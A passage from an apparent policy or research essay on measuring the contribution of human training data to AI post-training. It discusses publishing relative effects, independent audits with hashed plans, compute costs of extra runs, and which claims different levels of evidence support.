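*ABot-ER* (2026), on a reasoning model for robots, shows that much of this is practical even for a system with six rounds of training. For each round, the researchers report why they started it, what data they changed and where the weights came from. They kept their evaluation fixed so that later rounds would be comparable. They publish the scores from one round whose test results were contaminated, but base no claims on them.

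A company that does not want to reveal its absolute scores, suppliers or dataset sizes could publish relative effects instead. For example, it could report that replacing human preference labels with AI labels removed 12% of the gain from post-training, with a 95% interval of 5% to 20%. This figure is not the human share of the credit, because it includes any interaction between the human labels and other inputs. A rival would still learn which inputs it could do without, but publishing a year later would reduce that advantage.

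An outside auditor could check what the company keeps secret. The auditor would receive the plan before training, hold the test questions, inspect the logs of all runs, and check samples of the "automated" datasets for new human work. It would publish only the effects, their uncertainty and any departures from the plan. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of the plan and of the data to prove that nobody changed them afterwards. A hash is a short code that changes if the file does but reveals nothing about its contents.

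### If full-size runs cost too much

The strongest objection to this programme is its cost. All arms share one pretrained model, so each extra arm adds only the cost of post-training. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining. Three more runs of that size would have added about 11%. Developers have since greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, which strengthens the objection. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. If post-training costs as much as pretraining, nearly six extra runs would be prohibitive for most companies.

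The small runs cost much less, and some developers already do similar ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of individual data sources on smaller models with shorter training. In each test, half of the data came from the previous large-scale mixture and half from the new source. To run such tests in a factorial design, developers would mostly need to choose different arms.

A developer can also stop at any step, as long as it limits its claims to what that step supports:

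| Evidence | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|
| Four arms at full size | Human labels added about 3 points to this model, compared with AI labels |
| Factorial runs at three smaller sizes, with a stable effect | Human labels helped at every size tested and will probably help at full size |
| Factorial runs at one small size | Human labels helped a model of this size |
| A branch before the last round | One round without human labels lowered the score by about 1 point |
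| Data attribution | These human examples are the first ones to test |
| A list of data sources | People supplied some of the training data |

Running only the experiments in the first four rows of the cost table would cost about as much as two full-size runs, and testing only at 4 billion parameters would cost about 0.6 of one. If a component's effect is large and similar at both smaller sizes, the extra full-size runs may not change any decision. They are most useful when the effect shrinks, grows or changes direction between the smaller sizes, because extrapolation is least reliable then.
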